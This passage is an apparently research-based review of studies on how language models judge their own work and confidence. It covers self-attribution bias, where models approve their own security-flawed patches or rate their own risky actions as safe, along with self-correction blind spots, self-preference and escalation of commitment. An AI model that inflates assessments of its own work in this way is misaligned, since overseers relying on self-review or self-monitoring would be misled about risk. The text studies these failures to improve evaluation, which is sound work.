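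### Ratings of risk

The same pattern appeared when models rated risk instead of correctness. In one test, misleading text in the code prompted models to introduce a security weakness into patches, and the models then judged those patches. Every patch had a weakness, so approving one was always a mistake. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

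Other tests used simulated computer tasks, such as handling email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated an action's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but rated the same action at 0 when it was its own. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Two features of the computer tasks make the size of the effect less certain. The fresh-context prompt asked about an action that might be taken, while the other formats asked about one the model had supposedly already taken, so both the question and the apparent author of the action changed. Khullar and colleagues also excluded cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, or substituted a safer one. The model may have objected most in those cases, so excluding them could make the ratings look more lenient.

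### Why tests on stored examples miss the bias

Across pairs of models in the coding tests, the bias raised ratings most when a model rated a patch it had written itself. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, even though these formats placed the patches in Claude's own turn.

This comparison makes two simpler explanations less likely. If the fresh-context prompt merely sounded harsher, models should also have rated other models' patches more leniently in the other two formats. Extra text around the patch can't be the only cause either, although surrounding text can affect ratings. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports that seeing other agents' contributions raised some judges' ratings of an identical answer and lowered others'. This effect doesn't depend on ownership, because its direction stayed the same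 for every judge when the analysis excluded answers from the judge's own model family.

Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognise their own work. A patch by another model may not look like something the rater would have written, even when it is in the rater's turn. A model may also find it hard to follow its own text by saying it is wrong, because most replies in its training data don't contradict themselves. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

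Khullar and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget in the code-risk test and found no consistent effect on the bias. They suggest that longer reasoning sometimes weakened the bias because the reasoning that led to the action was no longer in the conversation, which made the action less recognisable as the model's own.

Developers usually test a reviewing model on a fixed set of examples, mostly written by people or other models. Such a test can make asking an agent to review its work in the same conversation look as reliable as asking in a fresh context. Suppose a developer blocks every patch rated below 6 because nearly all the broken patches in the test set score below 6. If the agent rates its own broken patches two points higher than it would rate those in the test set, patches that should score 4 or 5 will pass.

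Follow-up questions are appealing because they are easy to add and can reuse computation from the earlier turns. As a remedy, Khullar and colleagues suggest copying the action and the transcript into a new context before asking for a rating.

However, the bias doesn't always disappear with stored examples. One of the computer-use tests contained only stored actions and still produced a clear shift. The results for stored essays on ethical dilemmas are hard to interpret. According to the paper's text, lenient shifts were more common than harsh ones, but in its ranking of models, seven of the ten were harsher on average towards essays presented as their own.

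Khullar and colleagues' tests are also all short, and none covers agents that work for many turns or agents whose earlier turns have been replaced by a summary. The ratings aren't probabilities, so they can show a loss of discrimination but not how overconfident a model has become.

### Rating the options before and after a choice

One of Khullar and colleagues' smaller experiments comes closest to measuring the effect of choosing. The model rated every option of a multiple-choice question from 0 to 10, picked one, and then rated them all again. In the neutral condition, it chose and rated again in one reply, and nothing described the chosen option as its own. The other two conditions described the option as the model's own, either in the same reply or in a later turn.

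The chosen option's rating could rise just because attention was drawn to it. Khullar and colleagues checked for this by also presenting options the model hadn't chosen as if they were its answer. If all options gained equally, the cause would be anchoring, a pull towards whatever answer is visible. A larger gain for the option the model had really chosen would point to a bias in favour of its choice.

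A second problem affects many studies of human choice. Suppose a model's ratings vary from one attempt to the next, and average 7 for option A and 5 for option B. In the first round it happens to give both a 6. It then picks A, and in the second round its ratings average 7 and 5 again. The gap appears after the choice, but the choice didn't cause it and only revealed a preference that the first ratings didn't show.

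Like the other conditions, the neutral condition includes a choice followed by new ratings, so this statistical effect should be about equally large in all of them and largely cancel out when they are compared. The experiment also included 1,000 made-up questions that nobody could answer, where a higher second rating couldn't come from remembering a relevant fact.

Models did favour the options they had picked, but the effect was weaker than in the coding tests and varied more between models.

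### Errors that models correct only for other people

A model might also rate its own action leniently because it never checked for faults. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then measuring how often the model still reached the right answer. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as "1 + 1 = 3", to mistakes in long mathematical solutions.

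The "blind spot" is the share of this success that disappears when the error is in the model's turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error) / (accuracy after user's error)

For example, a model that corrects 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models could correct the same errors for a user, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the blind spot.

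The comparison isn't entirely even, though. A user's message invites a response, so it is natural for the model to correct an error there, but to correct an error in its own reply it has to interrupt itself unprompted. In the simplest example, it stops after giving the wrong answer. Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked models to evaluate the action in every format, and the bias still appeared.

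Tsui also planted the errors, and the figure for errors models made on their own is much lower. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if a user had written them, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8%. They could have caught at least that share in their own work. The share is small partly because models often lack the knowledge to notice such errors in any format.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training. Typical training conversations contain almost no replies in which the writer stops and corrects a mistake, while examples produced by reasoning models contain many. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Models trained to reason had a small blind spot, and in some cases a negative one, meaning they corrected their own errors more often than the user's.

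Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning didn't help, perhaps because their models were grading finished work rather than solving a problem. Training that rewards right answers teaches a model to go back over a failed calculation, because its answer would otherwise be wrong. It may not teach the model to rate its own patch more strictly, because stricter ratings wouldn't earn that reward.

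### Does the label matter, or the place in the conversation?

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B stopped favouring a visible quiz answer when the prompt said another language model had given it. But in Khullar and colleagues' experiments, naming the author of a patch hardly changed its rating. The average ratings for "you wrote this", "another model wrote this" and no stated author were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

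The two studies changed the label in different settings. In the quiz, the answer stayed in its original place above the second question, and only the description of its source changed. Khullar and colleagues varied the label in the fresh-context format, where the patch was in the user's message.

| Where the answer or patch appears | Model named as author, or no author named | Another model named as author |
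|---|---|---|
| In the earlier turn | Bias in both studies | No bias in the quiz |
| In the user's message | Little or no bias for patches | Little or no bias for patches |

The results are therefore compatible. A label may be able to remove the bias when text appears to be the model's own, even though it can't create the bias when the text is in the user's message. A model may treat text in its own turn as strong evidence that it wrote the text, and a user's claim that "you wrote this" as weak evidence.

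According to an appendix to Khullar and colleagues' paper, the rater in the tests on other models' work was told that a different model had produced it. If so, the label changed along with the true author, and the label could have caused some of the reduction that the paper attributes to recognition.

The kind of work may also matter. A patch contains many signs of who wrote it, but a model can't tell from the letter "b" whether it really chose that answer. This could explain why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a large bias for answers that experimenters had placed in the model's turn, while the bias that Khullar and colleagues found often vanished for patches by other models. A label could also have more effect in a quiz, where little else shows who answered.

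Nobody seems to have tested the most informative combination for agents, which is leaving a model's own patch in its own turn but attributing it to another instance in the next message.

### Liking one's own kind of work

Self-attribution bias is a change in a model's rating of a text when only the text's apparent source changes. It differs from self-preference, which is a model's tendency to favour text that it wrote, or that resembles what it would write, over text by others. Self-preference can occur even if nothing indicates who wrote the texts.

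Khullar and colleagues cite research that links self-preference to familiarity, since models give higher scores to text they find easy to predict, which includes their own. A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, which wouldn't be a bias.

Kaddour and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro shows why patch quality matters. Each model estimated the chance that its own patches and the other model's would succeed, with 25 patches in each group.

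| Judge | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

Most of GPT's apparent self-preference could be a view it shared with Gemini that GPT's patches were better. GPT gave its own patches estimates 23 points higher than it gave Gemini's patches, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points. If both models judged the difference in quality to be the same and each added the same bonus to its own work, the difference in quality would account for 21 points and the bonus for only 2. GPT did solve more tasks in the main experiment, but 21 points exaggerates its lead, which was 13 points (35% compared with 22%).

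Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference can't explain their main finding, because both judges were overconfident about both sets of patches. The judges worked in separate contexts from the agents that wrote the patches, so this result isn't evidence against self-attribution bias.

A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

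A model may also favour its own work because it misjudges what good work looks like. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standard it expects of its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard, not even the top two on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

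If a model writes weak research plans because its criteria for a good plan are wrong, it may also prefer those plans to better ones by people, since its own plans fit its criteria. That preference would come from poor judgement rather than bias toward its own work, so telling the model that someone else wrote the plans wouldn't correct it.

### Does leniency make a model persist?

An agent that overrates its own patch might also stick with it for too long. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for people investing more in a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini does this, using an investment task from a classic study of people.

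In the first experiment, the model gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions. It then learned how that division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. In a comparison condition, a predecessor had made the first investment. Each combination ran 500 times. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that went to the division chosen first.

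| Who made the first investment | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 | $14.41 |
| A predecessor | $5.18 | $14.19 |

People tend to give the most to a failing division when they chose it themselves. The model showed no sign of this escalation, and gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen than to one a predecessor had chosen. The difference may not come from ownership, because only the model that had made the first investment was told that its job depended on sound judgement.

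In a second experiment, the model advised an executive who had made the first investment. After poor results, it never endorsed his plan to put more money into the same division. It endorsed a plan to move the money elsewhere in only 12.6% of cases, so it wasn't simply advising him to switch.

Escalation appeared when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. After poor results, the escalation rate was 46.2% when one copy had the final say and 99.2% when they decided as equals. These rates may be unreliable, because the paper gives the same numbers, 0.462 and 0.992, as the average share of money for one division. It reports the overall average share as 0.487, but two groups of almost equal size would average about 0.73, so at least some of the reported numbers must be wrong.

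In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, his reputation was at risk, and he was going through a divorce while paying for a child's education. The model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in nearly every run.

This is weak evidence about the effect of choosing, because the model hadn't made any earlier choice. The prompt invented one, along with financial reasons to protect the division. A model playing this character faithfully might favour the division without any bias of its own. The experiment also had no version without these pressures, so it can't show which of them mattered.

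The first experiment is the most relevant to an agent working alone. It suggests that leniency need not make an agent persist with an action when the evidence against it is clear. The model in that experiment could see years of poor financial results, much as a coding agent can see a failed test, whereas Khullar and colleagues' models had to find the fault themselves by reading the patch. An agent may therefore abandon a patch that fails its tests but still approve an untested one.

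That is only a conjecture, since the studies used different tasks and Barkett and colleagues tested only one model, which newer ones have since replaced. Nobody seems to have checked whether the agents that rate their own broken patches most generously also take longest to abandon them, though this would be straightforward to do.

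## When does an agent commit, and does its stated confidence reflect the commitment?

To find out whether choosing changes an agent's confidence, an evaluator needs one estimate from before the choice and one from after it. This is difficult because a model that reasons in writing can settle on an action long before it announces or takes one.

### Finding the moment of choice

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment of commitment in gpt-oss-20b, an open model that reasons before it answers. The model moved through a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid but none of its earlier moves. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose left, right, up or down.

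The researchers cut off the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, usually 20 tokens apart. At each point they added text that forced an immediate answer and read the probabilities the model gave to the four moves. They defined commitment as the earliest of these points after which the preferred move never changed.

Across 1,276 decisions, the model committed to a move at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning, and typically wrote another 524 tokens afterward. The average probability of the move it finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

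The model's text revealed the choice much later than the forced answers did. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence where the model settled on its final move. In all but one of these decisions, the forced answers had already settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

The model committed earlier in short reasoning (32% of the way through, for the shortest quarter) than in long reasoning (60%, for the longest quarter). It committed earliest when it chose to go right, probably because it often favoured that move from the start. When it ended up going right, it had given that move an average probability of 0.66 before any reasoning, compared with 0.14 when it ended up going up or down.

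Okcu and colleagues cite two more studies from 2026, *Reasoning Theater* and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, as evidence that other reasoning models can also settle on an answer well before they stop writing. In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues found a gradual change, which they compare with work by Gai and colleagues on premature confidence. A smooth average could hide sudden changes at different points in different decisions. But the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and its probability typically stayed above 0.8 only from 65% of the way through. This suggests that the model usually settled on a move before its preference became strong.

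### Commitment without a point of no return

An evaluator watching the reasoning live can't be sure that the model has committed in this sense, because its preference could still change. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that its preference would switch at least once more.

New text can also undo the choice. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence in which the model appeared to look again and conclude that its second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time when the probability of the move it would otherwise have made was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A similar sentence that named no move changed the model's preference in only 9.6% of cases.

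The model might commit because it has just understood something about the grid. To check this, the researchers asked it six simple questions at many points in its reasoning, such as whether there was a wall to its left and whether it held the key. In the 45 decisions they could compare, the average uncertainty of its answers fell from 0.392 bits before commitment to 0.336 bits afterwards. If every answer were equally uncertain, that would be a rise from about 92% to 94% confidence on a yes-or-no question. The accuracy of its answers hardly changed, going from 82.8% to 83.0%.

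These questions are about the grid, so the answers don't show how likely the model thought it was to succeed. They suggest that the model rarely changed its mind because it had corrected a mistake about its surroundings. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers became right or wrong at the same moment in only 14 of those cases. The new choice could still have been well founded, because a model can work out a better route from facts it already has.

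### Which estimates really come before the choice?

Some evaluations of agents ask for a confidence estimate after the reasoning but just before the tool call. In the grid world, an estimate at that point would come after the model had chosen its move but before it acted. At the last point Okcu and colleagues tested, the answer they forced the model to give matched its actual move in every decision.

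If an agent settles on an action before an evaluator takes the first estimate, the evaluator can miss an effect of choosing. Suppose an agent would give 60% before it starts to reason, 75% once it has settled on an action halfway through its reasoning, and still 75% just before and just after the tool call. An evaluator who compares the last two estimates will find no change, although confidence rose by 15 points around the time of the choice. The rise may be justified by what the agent worked out, or it may be a bias, but the evaluator can't tell which from two estimates that both follow the choice.

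An evaluator could instead ask for the first estimate before the agent does any reasoning. The change in confidence would then reflect everything the agent learned by thinking, as well as any effect of choosing. The evaluator could also interrupt the reasoning early, but only with models whose reasoning they can see and cut off. They would also need a way to check that the model hasn't already chosen an action, such as the forced answers in the grid world.

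In longer tasks, the most important choice may come many steps before a given action. If a coding agent decides at step 5 to rewrite a module, the confidence estimates it gives before each later edit all come after that decision. The grid experiment couldn't show this, because the model chose each move without seeing any history. It also tested only one fairly small model on one grid, so the 49% figure may not apply elsewhere. An evaluator would have to measure when each agent commits on each task.

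### Does stated confidence predict the truth or the decision?

Once an agent has settled on an answer, its stated confidence could measure how likely the answer is to be right, or how ready the agent is to stand by it. Kumaran tried to separate the two by asking eight language models for three things in turn:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate request, it sees the question and its answer, and says how likely the answer is to be correct.
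3. In another separate request, it sees the question and its answer again, and decides whether to commit, which sends the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain, which replaces it with "I don't know."

The model doesn't know about the third step when it gives its confidence. Kumaran then measured how well that confidence predicted two outcomes, using AUROC for both. One was whether the answer was right, and the other was whether the model committed to it. The difference is the decision-truth gap:

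decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstaining − AUROC for correctness

For example, an AUROC of 0.78 for abstaining and 0.62 for correctness gives a gap of 0.16. A positive gap means confidence predicts whether the model abstains better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

Four of the models answered without reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They took two multiple-choice tests, one on short facts and one on harder science questions. The table covers these eight combinations of model and test.

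| Type of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Range of the gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal label, from "No chance" to "Almost certain" | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Log-probability confidence | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on the science test, where it answered 100 in more than 98% of cases.

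Stated confidence was a weak predictor of whether the model's answer was right but a much better predictor of whether the model would stand by it. Log-probability confidence predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, and it predicted the model's decisions about as well as it predicted correctness.

The gap for stated confidence also appeared in four models that reason before answering, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-oss-120B. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of 0.16. The contrast with log-probability confidence is less clear in these models, because stated confidence was better at picking out right answers in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could measure both. This is consistent with a final answer's token probabilities being uninformative once a model has reasoned to that answer.

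### Two explanations for the gap

A decision-truth gap can appear even if a model's stated confidence is an honest estimate of its chance of being right. Suppose a calibrated model gives 90% to half of its answers and 60% to the other half, and abstains whenever it gives 60%. In 100 answers, 45 of the 50 at 90% are right, as are 30 of the 50 at 60%. Confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because many answers at 60% are right and a few at 90% are wrong. The gap is 0.30, larger than any in the table.

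Kumaran therefore compares two accounts of stated confidence. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy reading of the evidence that the answer is correct, and the model abstains when the reading falls below a threshold. In the second, stated confidence also has a component that affects whether the model commits but is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

To test them, Kumaran used log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence. For each non-reasoning model and test, he fitted a straight line predicting stated confidence from log-probability confidence, then took the residual, which is stated confidence minus the line's prediction. If the line predicts 70% for an answer and the model states 85%, the residual is +15 points. He also did the reverse, predicting log-probability confidence from stated confidence and taking the residual. The table gives the median AUROCs, using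 verbal labels for stated confidence.

| What remains | Predicts correctness | Predicts abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part explained by log-probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Log-probability confidence, without the part explained by stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remaining part of stated confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it still helped to predict whether the model would commit. In all eight combinations, it predicted the decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran argues that this supports the second account, because under the first account the remaining part would be noise and would predict neither outcome.

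That argument works only if the noise affects the stated figure without affecting the decision. Suppose a model overrates an answer because a name in the question looks familiar. It states 85% when the evidence supports 70%, and then commits because 85% is above its threshold. The extra 15 points would help predict the decision but not whether the answer is correct, which is the pattern Kumaran found. But in this example 85% is the model's actual estimate of its chance of being right, and the model acts on that estimate even though it is too high.

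In several combinations, the residual was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Kumaran takes this as evidence that the residual isn't extra information about the truth. That seems right, but the result is also consistent with a mistake shared by the stated confidence and the decision. The requests for confidence and for a decision both show the model its earlier answer and ask it to judge that answer, while the log-probability comes from answering the original question. Anything about how the answer is shown that makes it look good could raise both stated confidence and the chance of committing.

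The experiment therefore shows that part of stated confidence predicts what a model will do without predicting whether it is right. It doesn't settle whether that part is readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about correctness. One way to find out would be to raise the penalty for a wrong answer before asking for confidence. This should make a model less ready to commit, but it shouldn't change its estimate of whether an answer it has already given is correct. Kumaran varied how cautious the final prompt was but collected the confidence figures without reference to that prompt, so the variation couldn't affect them.

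### Changing confidence inside the model

If confidence drives decisions, changing it inside a model should change what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests this with activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activations while it runs. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B four-option questions with "abstain" as a fifth choice. They found the pattern by comparing 25 cases where the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with 25 where the preference was slight.

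Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. In a statistical analysis, changes in the probabilities of the options accounted for about two thirds of the effect, and a change in how the model turned those probabilities into a decision accounted for about a quarter.

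This is strong evidence that something inside the model controls whether it answers, but weaker evidence that this something is an estimate of how likely the model is to be correct. The researchers built the pattern partly from the model's preference for answering over abstaining, so adding more of it could be expected to make the model answer more often.

Kumaran's later experiment avoids this problem. He built two patterns before any mention of abstaining, one from answers with high and low stated confidence and the other from answers with high and low log-probability confidence. He then removed what the two patterns had in common. In Gemma 4, pushing the remaining stated-confidence pattern downwards made the model abstain more often. Pushing it upwards had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Kumaran didn't repeat this test in Gemma 3, where the two patterns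 were too similar to separate.

Kumaran also trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's activations right after its answer, before it was asked to commit or abstain. They predicted which it would choose with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether its answer was correct with only 0.66. With activations from the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. He concludes that the signal for the decision emerges largely after the model has answered.

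If so, answering could itself create readiness to stand by the answer. But between these two points the model both read the options and chose one. The earlier paper by Kumaran and colleagues suggests that reading the options matters, because in Gemma 3 the activations after the options but before the answer already explained 39% of the variation in the confidence the model would later state. Measuring how well the activations at that point predict the decision would show how much the answer itself adds.

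### Decisions that follow the stated number

Barkan and colleagues take a more favourable view of stated confidence. In their contract game, models almost always accepted work when their own estimate of success was above a threshold and declined it otherwise. Each model received nine offers in a row to write a Python function. It earned $1 if it accepted and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and could decline at no cost. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and told it the result of each attempt.

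A model's threshold could depend on how much it had earned so far. From these thresholds, the researchers worked out how much each model seemed to value gains and losses. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive:

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Here *p* is the threshold, *w* is the money earned so far and *u* is the value of having that amount. For example, if a model with no earnings accepts only when its confidence is above 70%, and we set the value of $0 to 0 and of $1 to 1, then 0.7 + 0.3 × *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1) is about −2.3. Losing a dollar therefore matters more than twice as much to the model as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse, and Barkan and colleagues conclude that their decisions were roughly rational, given estimates that were too high.

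A threshold of 70% could also mean that the model doesn't fully act on its stated confidence. A risk-neutral model would behave the same way if it stated 70% but acted as if its chance of success were 50%. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from accepting most offers to accepting about half, which is the ideal rate, but its stated estimates fell much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to strong risk aversion, but it could equally mean that failure affected the model's choices more than its stated estimates. The instructions may have contributed, since they told the model to be more judicious after failing a contract.

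GPT-4o shows a similar mismatch in the steering paper, where Kumaran and colleagues told it to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold. According to their fitted model, when GPT-4o's log-probability confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 46%, even though the instruction called for an answer. Its confidence clearly influenced its decisions, but it was far more cautious than instructed.

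Barkan's and Kumaran's findings are compatible. Barkan and colleagues show that decisions follow stated confidence, and Kumaran shows that stated confidence predicts decisions better than it predicts the truth. Both findings would hold if a model formed a poor estimate and acted on it, or if it decided first and reported a number to match. The contract game can't distinguish these cases because the model gave its estimate and decision on one line, so it may already have decided when it gave the estimate.

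### When actions and stated beliefs disagree

A model's stated confidence matches its actions much less closely when it states its confidence in one conversation and acts in another. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models this way in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model for the probability of future events, such as a leading AI company reaching a certain revenue. In a separate conversation, they showed the model the odds from a forecasting site and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

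If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 80%, the model should bet against the event, because the market's probability is too high by the model's own estimate. Each model bet on the side its stated confidence supported at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side in most cases. Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain this, since six of the seven models always picked the right side in a practice round with a fair coin.

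A model could have good reason to change its estimate after seeing the market's odds, but that would explain only smaller bets, not bets on the wrong side. A model that moves part of the way towards the market, from 60% to 70%, should still bet against the event, and one that moves all the way has no reason to bet. Random choice is also unlikely to be the main cause of the wrong-side bets. The directions of each model's bets correlated at around 90% between two versions of the task, so something stable other than the model's stated confidence guided them.

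In a second experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that was guaranteed to be right. The prompt told them to use it only if they were unsure. Most searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but they often didn't search even when it was near zero. Mistral's stated confidence had almost no relationship to whether it searched.

Better-calibrated models didn't reliably act more consistently. Pal and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.17 between calibration and consistency across the experiments, though this figure is very imprecise because it comes from seven models. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the questions rather than the actions, since stated confidence varies with how an evaluator asks for it.

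A model's actions and stated beliefs can agree even when they come from separate requests. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) asked models for their beliefs after they had acted in games with hidden information, without showing them the action they had taken. Where the models' actions responded to the state of the game, Qwen's actions matched its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, and Mistral's 17 points. OLMo's actions showed no such agreement.

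Sometimes a model states the relevant fact correctly but acts against it. In three of the grid-world decisions that Okcu and colleagues examined closely, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The question may have drawn the model's attention to the wall, so the model may not have used that fact when it chose its move.

A model can also act on a belief that is badly wrong. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had models play a chess variant in which each side can secretly make any of its pieces the royal one, and capturing that piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of pieces it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and only one of those pieces was royal.

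These captures are consistent with the model's stated beliefs, so they show poor calibration rather than a split between belief and action. The 1 in 62 figure also covers only pieces the model could capture, which are less likely than others to be royal. A rational player would allow for this, but it means the figure doesn't describe the model's beliefs in general.

The result also depends on the model and the test set-up. A follow-up paper, *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026), found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's beliefs again scored worse than treating every piece as equally likely to be royal. Most of this deficit disappeared on the same day when Joshi rebuilt the prompts and software around the model. With the rebuilt set-up, Gemini 3.7 scored slightly better than equal probabilities.

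### What a rise after acting can mean

Suppose an agent gives its fix a 60% chance of working before editing the code and 75% afterwards, before running any tests. If the figure is purely an estimate of success, the agent has either learned something by writing the fix or become overconfident. If the figure partly expresses readiness to stand by the fix, it could rise without any change in how likely the agent thinks the fix is to work. The new figure would then help predict whether the agent will submit the fix or defend it against criticism, but a user couldn't rely on it to decide whether to skip a review.

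A rational agent can expect to become readier to submit a patch as the patch nears completion, but it can't expect its probability of success to rise. A predictable rise in stated confidence is therefore an error if the number is a probability, but may be normal if it measures readiness. Either way, the number misleads a user who asked for a probability and reads it as one.

None of these studies shows that an agent's readiness to stand by its own work causes the rises in confidence seen in working agents. Kumaran asked for confidence only after the model had answered, so his data can't show whether the part of confidence that predicts commitment grows when a model acts. This readiness also can't explain every rise, because in Kaddour and colleagues' coding study, confidence rose sharply once a patch was complete even though the agents giving the estimates hadn't written it.

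The explanation is easier to apply to agents that judge their own work, such as the Claude Sonnet models whose confidence rose as they worked through coding tasks. Researchers could test it by asking such an agent for its confidence before and after an edit, then letting it choose whether to submit the patch or hand the task back. If the rise in confidence predicts which patches the agent submits but not which ones work, it reflects something other than better knowledge of the patch. Nobody seems to have run this test on a coding agent.

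## Can changes in confidence be predicted in advance?

If an agent's stated confidence is a probability, an evaluator can find some errors in it without knowing which attempts succeeded. By the martingale property, a rational agent can't expect its estimate to rise or fall. So if agents that report 80% confidence halfway through their tasks report 90% on average at the end, at least one of those figures is miscalibrated.

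### Regressing the change on the earlier estimate

He and colleagues turned this idea into a statistic, the Martingale Score. They took an earlier belief and a later one for each of many questions, and fitted the line

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b_prior + error

The score is the slope, β₁. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low, so existing leanings get stronger. He et al. call this belief entrenchment. If the slope is negative, high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, which suggests over-correction. With a slope of 0.10, an average belief of 50% and no average change, a belief of 80% rises by 3 points and a belief of 20% falls by 3.

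The martingale property requires both the slope and the intercept, β₀, to be zero. If every estimate falls by 20 points, the slope is zero but β₀ is −0.20, so an evaluator who looks only at the slope will miss a predictable fall.

He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. GPT-4o also rated the tested model's belief after each step of reasoning.

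| Kind of question | Average score per step |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of real events | 0.037 |
| Opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments | 0.103 |
| Whether a conference will accept a paper, given its reviews | 0.086 |

The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, system prompt and kind of question. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, 12 of 18 scores were negative, though none significantly. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions.

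The score partly passed a check on whether it measures entrenchment. A system prompt telling models to argue only for their existing belief doubled the average score on forecasting, from 0.031 to 0.062, but gave three of the six models a negative score on paper acceptance.

The judge is the weakest part of the method. It was told to give its own view as an independent observer, so a one-sided argument could change its ratings even if the reasoning model's belief stayed the same. The judge also received all the steps in one list, with an instruction to rate each step using only that step and the earlier ones. If later steps influenced its ratings of earlier ones, that alone could create a positive slope. Suppose a rational reasoner starts at 50% and moves to 80% or 20% equally often. A judge that knows the ending might rate the start at 56% in the first case and 44% in the second, so the higher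 starting ratings would be followed by increases and the lower ones by decreases. The judge's ratings agreed well with those of two people, but these people did the same task and could have been influenced by later steps too.

### Comparing movement with certainty gained

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) derives another test from the martingale property. An agent that keeps changing its mind should, on average, become more certain. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in an estimate, and the uncertainty of an estimate *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). For a rational agent, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence.

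The agent in the earlier example gives its patch a 0.70 chance and then runs some tests. Its estimate rises to 0.847 with probability 0.785 and otherwise falls to 0.163.

Expected movement = 0.785 × (0.847 − 0.70)² + 0.215 × (0.163 − 0.70)² ≈ 0.079

Uncertainty starts at 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210. Its expected value after the tests is

0.785 × 0.847 × 0.153 + 0.215 × 0.163 × 0.837 ≈ 0.131

The expected fall is therefore also 0.079.

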